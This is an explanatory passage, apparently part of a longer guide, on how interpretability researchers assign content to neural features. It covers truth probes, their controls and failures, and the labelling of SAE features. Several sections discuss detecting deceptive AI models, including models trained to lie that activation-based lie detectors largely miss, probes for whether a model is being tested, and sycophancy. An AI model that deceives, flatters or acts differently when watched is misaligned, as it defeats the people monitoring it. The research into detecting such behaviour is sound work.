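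If all the cows have horns that the camera cannot make out in the dark, "large animal with no visible horns" fits the same record as "horse or cow at night". Both labels make the response to the cow correct, but the first is harder to reject as contrived because it is simple and contains no "or".

A defender of accuracy could instead count only the correlation under good conditions, such as daylight. By day, "horse" correlates perfectly with the feature, but so do the other two candidates, so the restriction only produces a tie. The restriction also needs a justification, because the correlations alone don't establish which conditions are good.

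### What evolution or training selected

One possible justification appeals to what the feature is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan therefore regard pumping as the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. A function-based account of content treats misrepresentation as a malfunction too. If evolution or training selected a state because it responded to horses, the state represents horses, and it malfunctions when it fires at a cow.

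A function-based account of what a neuron represents can give a very different answer from the neuron's correlations. Many animals flee from a dark shape that rapidly grows larger. Suppose one such shape in twenty is a hawk, fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and an animal that ignores a hawk loses the equivalent of 100 units. Ignoring a shape then loses the animal 5 units on average, so it does better to flee every time. A neuron that fires at all these shapes has a precision of 1 for "growing dark shape" and 0.05 for "predator". Yet Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, observe that people widely assume the animal represents something dangerous, which a pattern of light is not. A function-based account can explain this assumption, because the response benefits the animal by helping it avoid predators.

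For the farm robot, the answer depends on the training photographs. If they included cows at night with the label "cow", each wrong response increased the network's error, so training discouraged such responses without quite eliminating them. This favours "horse" as the content. But if all the photographs showed animals by day, responding to horses and responding to large animals without visible horns reduced the error equally, so the training history does not show which label is correct. The same objection applies to the growing dark shape, because the ancestors that survived detected predators by responding to such shapes.

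Language models add a further difficulty because they are first trained to predict text, and some people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A feature that fires on this sentence may have reduced the prediction error because it follows what writers believe. Its function would then be to track common opinion, and the firing would not be a malfunction. Also, not every feature needs a function of its own. Training adjusts the network to improve its final output, and a network could recognise horses by combining many features that each respond to an odd mixture of things.

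Baker and colleagues also discuss functions that seem too new for selection to explain. For example, human neurons may represent technologies that did not exist a few generations ago. To cover such cases, some philosophers define a part's function as its contribution to the system's current goals. A goal is roughly an outcome that the system reaches from many starting points and despite obstacles. On this definition, if the robot gets horses into the stable even when a gate is closed or an animal runs off, a feature that helps it find horses has the function of doing so, whatever happened in training.

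It is hard to define goals so that not everything has them. Some versions of this view attribute goals even to a Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A system may also have conflicting goals. Even for V1, as Baker and colleagues note, scientists disagree about whether the function is to encode natural scenes efficiently, to support object recognition or to establish certainty, so they may also disagree about which activity in V1 is an error.

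### What the system goes on to predict and do

A use-based account assigns a label according to what the robot did after the feature fired. If the robot led the animal to the stable and its network predicted that a lamp would reveal a mane, but the lamp revealed horns, then the robot made a mistake and "horse or cow at night" was the wrong label. If the network had instead given a mane and horns equal probability, and the robot had waited for better light, the disjunctive label would have been right and there would have been no mistake. The account can therefore distinguish the labels even if the training history does not.

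However, the prediction of a mane also has content, and someone could ask why it is about manes rather than "manes, or horns in the dark". In a language model, these questions end at the output, a set of probabilities for the next word that anyone can compare with the word that follows. But errors there are errors about text, and "Sydney" may be the correct prediction if a misinformed author wrote the text. Chalmers thinks it is tricky to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world, although he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world.

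Actions also depend on goals. Leading the animal to the stable makes equal sense whether the robot takes it for a horse and aims to stable horses, or takes it for a cow and aims to stable cows. Seeing the robot leave cows in the field by day makes the second explanation less likely, but only if the robot's goals do not change at night.

A model's behaviour may not fit any one content well. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, whose method can alter a middle layer of a language model so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as expected if it now represents the tower as being there. Yet it does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would draw both conclusions. The altered state might imperfectly represent the proposition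 that the tower is in Rome, or it might be an association that works only from the tower's name to the city, and a use-based account gives no clear way to decide.

### The interpretation that makes most sense of the whole

Since beliefs and goals explain actions only in combination, some philosophers assign contents to all of a system's states at once. Donald Davidson called this project radical interpretation in 1973, and his interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. In David Lewis's version, published a year later, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts.

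Davidson and Lewis both rely on a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter has to begin by assuming that most of the subject's beliefs are true, while Lewis prefers to ascribe the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. This handles the cow case well, because a person might also mistake a cow for a horse in the dark. Leading the animal to the stable and predicting a mane were reasonable if the robot made that mistake, but not if the feature merely represented "horse or cow at night".

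But charity can also explain away real mistakes. When a language model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a charitable interpreter could say that the model uses "capital" to mean "largest city", which would make the answer true. The trip to Sydney to see the national parliament counts against this, unless the model also means something different by "parliament". An interpreter can keep making such adjustments to fit awkward behaviour, so critics object that many interpretations fit a system equally well. Choosing the one with the fewest adjustments may reflect the interpreter's convenience as much as a fact about the system.

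Chalmers nevertheless wants to turn radical interpretation into a practical research programme for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability. He argues that people need to know a system's goals and its model of the world to explain and predict its actions, and that a list of active concepts does not provide this. The long-term aim is a "thought log" of all of a system's important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he would also count simple states as attitudes, such as a thermostat's representation of the current temperature.

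A thought log for the farm robot has to record a specific content, such as "this is a horse", so the programme needs a way to decide which content a feature represents. Chalmers does not expect either information or use to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, which do not trigger the senses as horses do. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves several contents possible. As a way to combine the two, he points to experiments on a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to read from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to represent the other colour, the network's moves suited the altered board better.

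Even a perfect account of a network's internal workings might not settle what some of its states represent. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could have the same internal states as someone on Earth, yet be thinking of the other liquid when thinking of "water". If this is right, what a state represents also depends on the surroundings. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment where available, or limiting the log to descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be correct on both planets.

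### Four criteria for neurons

Baker and colleagues likewise combine several ideas. In their view, neuroscientists should say that some neural activity represents a property only if it meets four criteria:

- Correspondence: the activity correlates with the property. This is necessary, because an animal that recognises red fruit needs internal states that vary with the fruit. It is not sufficient, because neural activity also correlates with all sorts of things that it does not represent.
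- Causing behaviour: the correspondence contributes to behaviour related to the property. Scientists use representations to explain why animals act as they do, and activity without effects explains no actions.
- Exclusivity: the activity makes a contribution that nothing else makes, so that blocking it also blocks the behaviour. Otherwise it might be a mere relay, or only a part of the representation.
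- Teleology: there is a purpose that determines when the activity is in error. Without one, nobody can distinguish a misrepresentation from a correct representation of something else.

Exclusivity is the most questionable of these. An aircraft may have two altimeters, either one enough to fly by, and both represent its altitude. Baker and colleagues allow parallel activity to form part of the same representation, so they could treat the two altimeters as one representation. By the same reasoning, a feature in an artificial network that has a backup elsewhere is not *the* representation of a property, even if it carries the information and has effects.

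They acknowledge the disjunction problem in their teleology criterion but do not solve it. They accept that a function could come from past selection or present goals, and ask researchers to say which they mean. When a study cannot meet all four criteria, they recommend describing its results as correlations or causal effects instead of representations. This would be a sensible rule for feature labels too.

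### Four requirements for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein address the narrower question of whether an internal state of a language model is belief-like. They know in advance that they are looking for a representation of truth, so they do not have to decide among all possible contents. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the readout to be mostly right about matters on which we can expect the model to have true beliefs. This requirement rests on the argument from success and on charity. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy, and a researcher should likewise start with settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model with misleading training data could reasonably believe falsehoods. They rejected this because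 reasonableness is much harder to test and explains success less well than truth does. Accuracy alone cannot identify a belief state, as the failures of truth probes on negated statements show.

Coherence means that the readings for related statements fit together. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is close to 1, the reading for "Paris is not in France" should be close to 0, and rephrasing a statement should not change its reading. Otherwise there is no single view of the world to attribute to the model. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

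This test can reveal that a direction is being read backwards. Readings of 0.95 for "Paris is in France", 0.90 for "Toronto is in Canada" and 0.88 for both together are coherent, since a combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts. If someone reads falsity as truth, the readings become 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. Each still adds up to 1 with the reading for its negation, but the combination is now more probable than either part, which is incoherent. But a feature that tracks what is true in some consistent fictional world would pass every such test. Herrmann and Levinstein give this as an example of a structure that satisfies coherence without being belief. Another example is what most Westerners believe.

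Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. Researchers want to read beliefs on questions whose answers they do not know, and they can do this only if a method that works on settled facts also works elsewhere. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would not credit it with a single belief-like representation. They cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

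Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, in the way that beliefs guide action. If changing a supposed truth representation from "true" to "false" makes the model's answers systematically worse, this is evidence of use. But true beliefs do not always lead to true answers, because a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs. Researchers therefore need some idea of the model's aims to predict the effect of a change.

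Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its results, and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models strongly met the accuracy requirement. They also met the use requirement, since steering along the truth directions that the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. These directions were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse.

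None of the requirements failed outright, but coherence was only moderate in all the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes, whose readings can serve as probabilities, and by applying probes across datasets. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions according to some philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

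This is better evidence for belief-like states than accuracy alone. But there is no agreed level of coherence at which a state counts as a belief, and a reliable effect on behaviour does not establish that the state has the role of a belief. Steering might, for example, make a model more inclined to agree with whatever it reads. A feature that tracks common opinion could also meet all four requirements on settled facts, because it would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and a model could use it to produce good answers. Distinguishing it from a truth feature would require testing statements that are widely believed but false.

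### Can only behaviour validate a claim?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that methods that look inside a model are too fragile to answer the field's central questions, such as whether models have states like beliefs or desires. A more extreme view is that only behaviour can validate a claim about a feature. Whether that view is right depends on the claim.

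Behaviour is the wrong test for the claim that information about a property is present. In Haynes and Rees's experiment with hidden gratings, a test of behaviour alone would have led to the false conclusion that V1 carried no information about the tilt. A comparison with the gratings actually shown confirmed that the information was present.

A claim that a system treats something as true needs behavioural evidence, because it is a claim about what the system will do. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, for example, probe readings indicated whether a model would take back an answer, even where the readings did not match the facts. Judged only against the facts, those readings would have been errors, although they were informative about the model.

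A model's answers alone don't show what it believes. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and one that believes the capital is Canberra but answers deceptively will both answer "Sydney". To distinguish them, a researcher can observe other behaviour, such as where the model sends someone who wants to visit parliament, or look for an internal state that differs between the two. Changing that state and observing the output is still a behavioural test in a broad sense, but it requires access to the model's internals. On very easy questions, the correct answer is a good guide to what the model believes, so researchers can start there.

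Behaviour is even more important for a claim about the system's own state, such as its confidence, because outside facts cannot settle the claim. Suppose a feature reads 0.9 on 100 answers, of which only 60 are correct. If the model defends these answers and declines to look them up, it is acting as if it were 90 per cent sure. The feature then appears to track the model's confidence, and the model is overconfident. A feature that read 0.6 on the same answers would match the facts better, but it would track the model's reliability rather than its confidence.

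A model's behaviour can confirm that it is in some state without showing that it represents that state. Chalmers discusses an SAE feature labelled "sycophancy" that is active when a language model is sycophantic. People can flatter others without thinking of it as flattery, or even having the concept, and the same may be true of the model. If the label means only that the model is flattering someone, the model's output is enough to check the label. If it means that the model has the concept of sycophancy, or has flattery as a goal, researchers would also have to show that the feature plays the corresponding role in the model's reasoning and planning.

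## Testing a probe against the facts

Researchers can determine whether a network carries information about a property without any evidence from its behaviour. They train a probe to read the property from the network's activations and compare its readings with the correct answers. Probes often score highly, but the scores may have causes that have little to do with the property, so most of the procedure is ruling these out.

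### Choosing the inputs, the token and the layer

The researcher starts with inputs whose labels nobody disputes. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses sets of statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the classes of animals. In five of the six sets, every statement follows a single template, as in "The city of Bhopal is in India". A template makes true and false statements look alike, so a probe cannot easily separate them by length or style.

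The next choice is which token to probe. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "The" in "The earth is round" therefore contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, so a probe for whether the whole statement is true has to use activations from the end. Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who proposed the four requirements for beliefs, used the last word of each statement in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). In their initial tests, the full stop after that word worked about as well.

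Researchers differ in how they choose which layer to probe. Levinstein and Herrmann probed three late layers, since a model seems likely to process a sentence's grammar and meaning before evaluating whether it is true. Bürger and colleagues measured the distance between true and false statements at each layer, relative to the spread within each group, and picked the layer where this ratio was largest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* calculated the same ratio for several tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so it trained a probe at every layer.

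Trying every layer and reporting the best score makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a network has 40 layers, none of which contains any information about the property, and the test has 100 statements. Each layer's accuracy will typically fall within about 5 points of 50 per cent. If the layers vary independently, the best of them will score about 61 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so the real effect is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of statements and reporting its score on another easily avoids the problem.

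### Training and scoring

The usual probe for a yes-or-no property is the logistic regression described earlier. With its weighted sum written out, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

Here p is the probe's reading for one statement, h is the list of activations, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w contains one weight for each activation. Researchers call w the truth direction.

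Only a probe's score on held-out statements is evidence that it has found something general. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Testing the Limits*, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the training set of city statements has 1,116 entries. With more weights than statements, a linear probe can almost always fit any training labels perfectly, even random ones.

Many studies report this score as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the same quantity as choice probability, with true and false statements in place of the subject's two answers. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every true statement below every false one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the researcher sets the threshold between "true" and "false", so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements if its threshold is wrong.

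Held-out statements from the same set share its peculiarities, so the next test uses a topic the probe was not trained on. Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions in activation space that carried most of the information about truth across topics. A new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Something in the city statements evidently correlated with truth only on that topic, and a test on held-out city statements would not have revealed this.

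### Comparing the probe with the raw text

A probe may succeed because the answer is easy to guess from the words. To check this, a researcher can train a second classifier on the text alone, for example on which words each statement contains, and see how much more accurate the probe is.

Pairing words carefully can prevent this second classifier from separating true statements from false ones. For example, four statements can place Paris or Toronto in France or Canada, and two of them are true. A linear classifier that uses only the words gives each name a weight and adds up the weights. The two true statements together contain each name once, and so do the two false ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the classifier cannot put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it. A linear probe that separates all four must be using a combination of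 city and country that the network has computed.

However, the network may have computed this combination without having learned anything, because even random weights mix their inputs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the language model Pythia-6.9B through its training. In one task, the model reads a sentence that mentions two people and has to name the one who receives something. A probe for this task was already 92.8 per cent accurate on the untrained network. If a probe on the trained network reaches 95 per cent, most of that score can be explained without anything the network learned. *Learning to Read Out* therefore also compares its probe with controls built from the prompt's tokens or from random numbers.

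### Arbitrary labels

Alternatively, the probe may have memorised the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They studied probes that identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe that recognises the word "walk" in the activations can learn to answer "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

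Their control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Walk" might always have tag 17, for example. The tags follow no rule of English, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

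Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the arbitrary ones, while another scores 95 and 70 per cent. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the second. The first could have reached most of its score by memorising a label for each word. The second is much worse at memorising, so its 95 per cent is better evidence that the activations contain information about parts of speech.

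Hewitt and Liang's own results were similar to these invented ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The more flexible probe was a tenth of a point more accurate but more than 20 points less selective. Reducing its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered accuracy almost imperceptibly and recovered about half the lost selectivity. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

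Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Later researchers found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution to that task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on arbitrary labels reflects only the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained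 one, so the score must also depend on how clearly the activations identify each word.

Both criticisms mean that selectivity can show only whether memorising words could explain a probe's accuracy, not whether the probe memorised them. A probe with a selectivity of 5 points may still be reading parts of speech. Researchers continue to use the method for this limited purpose. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigns a random part of speech to each word in its dataset.

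For a truth probe, the arbitrary labels must be tied to something that recurs across statements, such as countries. A researcher could toss a coin for each country and use the result to label every statement that mentions it. If each statement had its own coin toss, nothing learned from the training statements would help with new ones, and any probe should score 50 per cent. A higher score would reveal a mistake, such as the same statements appearing in both the training and test sets, but a score of 50 would not show how well the probe can memorise countries.

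### Negated statements

Truth probes had worked on new topics before Levinstein and Herrmann tried them on a new sentence form. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small network with three hidden layers, for the language model LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, but not on scientific facts. Then they tested it on scientific facts and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

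| Test | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated facts | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Negated facts, with negations about companies in the training set | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The scores in the second row are worse than chance. If adding "not" to a sentence did not change a probe's reading at all, the probe would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 0.18 on the negated facts. The actual scores lie between 0.18 and 0.5, so adding "not" did change the probe's readings, but far too little to match the change in truth.

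For the third row, Levinstein and Herrmann added the scientific facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. The probe still did only slightly better than chance. They conclude that the probe had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not in even slightly different sentences. The third test may be harsher than it appears, because a flexible probe that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to misclassify the negation, even if information about truth was available to it.

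### A direction that allows for negation

Bürger and colleagues explained this kind of failure with two directions in activation space. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones. They approximate the activations a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

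where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

For affirmative statements, the two directions always occur together, so a probe trained only on these learns their sum, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G − t_P instead. If the two directions are at right angles, the reading for a true affirmative statement is the square of the length of t_G plus the square of the length of t_P. For a true negated statement, it is the first square minus the second:

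| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | True affirmative statement | True negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

False statements get the same readings with the opposite sign. The probe works on affirmative statements in every row. On negated statements, it reverses true and false in the first row, does not separate them in the second, and separates them correctly in the third.

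*Testing the Limits* found a similar progression inside Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They worked on both kinds only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and t_G dominated after that. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so their pair of directions may describe a transitional stage in the computation.

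This does not fully explain what Levinstein and Herrmann found, because their probes failed in the last layers of the network. They used an older model and a more flexible probe, and either could be the cause.

Bürger and colleagues used their analysis to build a new probe. They first estimated t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on each topic, choosing the directions that brought the approximation above closest to the real activations. They then used logistic regression to find a third direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. Next, they reduced each statement to two numbers, its positions along t_G and this third direction. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on those numbers. Including the second number allows the threshold for "true" to differ slightly between affirmative and negated statements.

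On topics missing from its training set, the new probe was 93.9 per cent accurate. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements reached 94.6 per cent. So for new topics, including negated statements in the training set solved the negation problem, and the special method did not improve accuracy.

The new probe did help with less familiar material. In role-playing scenarios, such as one in which the model is an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem, the probe told lies from truthful replies with 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. The result is encouraging, but the test included only 104 replies from 26 scenarios, and Bürger and colleagues had left out the ambiguous ones, so it does not show how the probe would perform in ordinary conversations.

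### How far truth probes generalise

Earlier evidence was mixed. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested many combinations of training set, method and layer on the model Llama-2-13b-chat. The best probe kept 92 per cent of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset, but only 36 per cent of the combinations kept more than 80 per cent.

Recent studies have examined which kinds of change make a probe fail. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) covers probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. These probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed on other kinds of task. The paper concludes that different kinds of task use separate directions for truth and that no direction is universal.

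*Testing the Limits* varied the difficulty of the task but not the subject. One set of statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on similar statements with only two cities reached 0.57, although the information was clearly available and both sets required the same kind of geographical knowledge. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation worked much less well on equations with two, and worse still on those with three.

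The subject of the statements mattered less than one might expect. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. This is evidence against each subject having its own truth direction, at least for statements that need only one or two steps to check. The harder statements were also longer, so *Testing the Limits* could not rule out that length contributed to the probes' failure on them.

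Changing the prompt can also affect a probe's accuracy. When *Testing the Limits* put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements performed far worse when the question was included. A probe meant for conversations should therefore be tested on conversations, even if it is reliable on isolated sentences.

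Training the model to behave differently can cause an even larger drop. *Did You Lie* tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. For detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 on the instructed models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, at 0.82. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attributes the judge's result partly to how the researchers verified the models' hidden beliefs, which favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning.

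### Probes that read the format

A probe can pass every test on held-out data for the wrong reason if all the data share the same flaw. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for three types of reasoning: deduction from rules, generalisation from examples, and inference to the best explanation. As is common practice, they took each type from a different benchmark, with 250 questions from each. At layer 32 of the model Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy.

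Since each type came from a single benchmark, "deduction" and "from the first benchmark" were the same label. A probe for the benchmark also scored 100 per cent, and the result could not show which of the two the activations contained. The benchmarks differed in vocabulary and subject. One of them also had two possible answers per question, whereas the others had four. This difference alone should allow a classifier to reach 67 per cent, by recognising every question with two answers and guessing between the other two types. (Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3 per cent for such a classifier, which seems to be an error.)

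To remove the influence of format, they predicted each question's activations from its benchmark, its number of possible answers and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, which is about chance for three types. They conclude that the original probe had detected only the format.

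This conclusion goes too far, because the test would have given the same result even if the network had a perfect feature for the type of reasoning. Suppose a feature were always 10 for deduction and 0 for the other types. Predicting its value from the benchmark would give 10 for the deduction benchmark and 0 for the others, so subtracting the prediction would leave 0 everywhere. The procedure removes any average difference between the benchmarks, and a linear probe needs such a difference to work. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real information about reasoning, and they suggest that future work subtract only the effects of answer count and response length.

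Their experiment does show that the 100 per cent score was not evidence for a reasoning feature. Subtraction cannot separate two labels that always coincide, so researchers need to collect different data. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which all types of reasoning share the same format and vocabulary. They also advise researchers to report how well a probe can identify the source of each input, and to be suspicious if this score equals the main one.

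The same problem could easily affect a probe for whether a model is being tested. If the tests come from multiple-choice benchmarks and the ordinary exchanges come from chat logs, the probe may only detect multiple-choice questions. A better dataset would include tests that look like casual chats and ordinary requests for help with multiple-choice homework.

### When the property is rare

Test sets usually contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but many properties that people want to detect are rare in practice. Suppose that a probe for deception fires on 95 per cent of deceptive replies and on 5 per cent of honest ones. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common deception is. For 100,000 replies, the results are:

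| Share of deceptive replies | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

If 1 per cent of replies are deceptive, roughly five out of six alarms are false. The probe has not become any worse at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones. There are simply so many more honest replies that 5 per cent of them outnumber nearly all of the deceptive ones. In general, if the probe fires on a share h of the positive cases and a share f of the negative ones, and the property has frequency π, then

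precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

Recall, AUROC and balanced accuracy do not depend on π, so they do not reveal the problem. Ordinary accuracy is even more misleading. When 1 per cent of replies are deceptive, a detector that never fires would be 99 per cent accurate, while the probe in the example would be 95 per cent accurate.

To reach 90 per cent precision at this frequency, the probe would have to fire on no more than about one in 940 honest replies. A small test cannot confirm such a low rate. The city test set in *Testing the Limits* contains 239 true and 239 false statements. If a probe for false statements produced no false alarms on the 239 true ones, its real false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.3 per cent. At that rate, more than half of its alarms would be false if the property were present in 1 per cent of inputs. Confirming a rate near one in 1,000 takes several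 thousand negative examples, preferably from the setting where people will use the probe.

A probe with low precision may still be useful if a person or a slower test can review each alarm. The probe in the example reduces the number of replies to check from 100,000 to 5,900 and misses only 50 deceptive ones. It would not be a good basis for deciding automatically that a particular reply is deceptive.

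### Setting the standard in advance

Researchers who can choose the layer, the controls and the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any probe appear successful. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows how to prevent this. It studies neural networks trained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Clinicians have long described these recordings with standard measurements, such as the strength of the signal in a certain frequency band. The study tested whether 63 of these measurements could be decoded from each of three networks on each of five clinical tasks, for a total of 945 combinations.

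It divided the recordings into three parts and kept each person's recordings within one part, so that a probe could not score well by recognising individual people. It trained the probes on the first part and used the second to choose the layer and decide whether a measurement passed. It computed the final scores on the third part, so the choice of layer could not inflate them.

To pass, a probe had to exceed a score that the researchers had registered in advance. It also had to beat two control probes by a fixed margin. One was trained on the same measurements, shuffled so that each was paired with a recording other than its own. The other had to predict random numbers. If either control had done nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe's score would have reflected the flexibility of the method.

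Of the 945 combinations, 847 passed. Fixed standards are especially important with so many tests. If all 945 probes were useless and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 47 would still pass.

These controls would not have exposed the problem with the reasoning benchmarks. Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with the format, so a probe that detects only the format will easily beat a shuffled control. A truth probe needs the same advance commitments, as well as balanced data and tests on new topics, negated sentences and different prompts.

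A probe that meets these standards shows that a simple readout can recover information about the property at a certain layer and token, from inputs like those in the test. This is enough to call the property decodable. Concluding that the network represents the property would require the decoder's dictum, the inference from decodability to representation. Testing whether the model uses the information requires experiments that change the activations.

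## Testing the label given to a discovered feature

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have already chosen, but they label an SAE feature only after finding it, based on the inputs on which it fires. They test the label by checking whether it predicts where the feature fires in text they didn't use to choose the label.

### From examples to a label

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated version of this procedure in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then predicted each neuron's activity from its label. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match between predicted and actual activity.

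Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. They ran language models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they collected 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fired, highlighted the tokens it fired on and noted how strongly. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read these passages and wrote a short label. One feature fired on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model labelled it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

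### How the automated scores work

To score a label, researchers give it to a second language model, the scorer, which has not seen the feature's activity on the test passages. In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Suppose that a feature has the label "legal terms" and that the test sentence is "The judge dismissed the appeal" (the numbers are invented):

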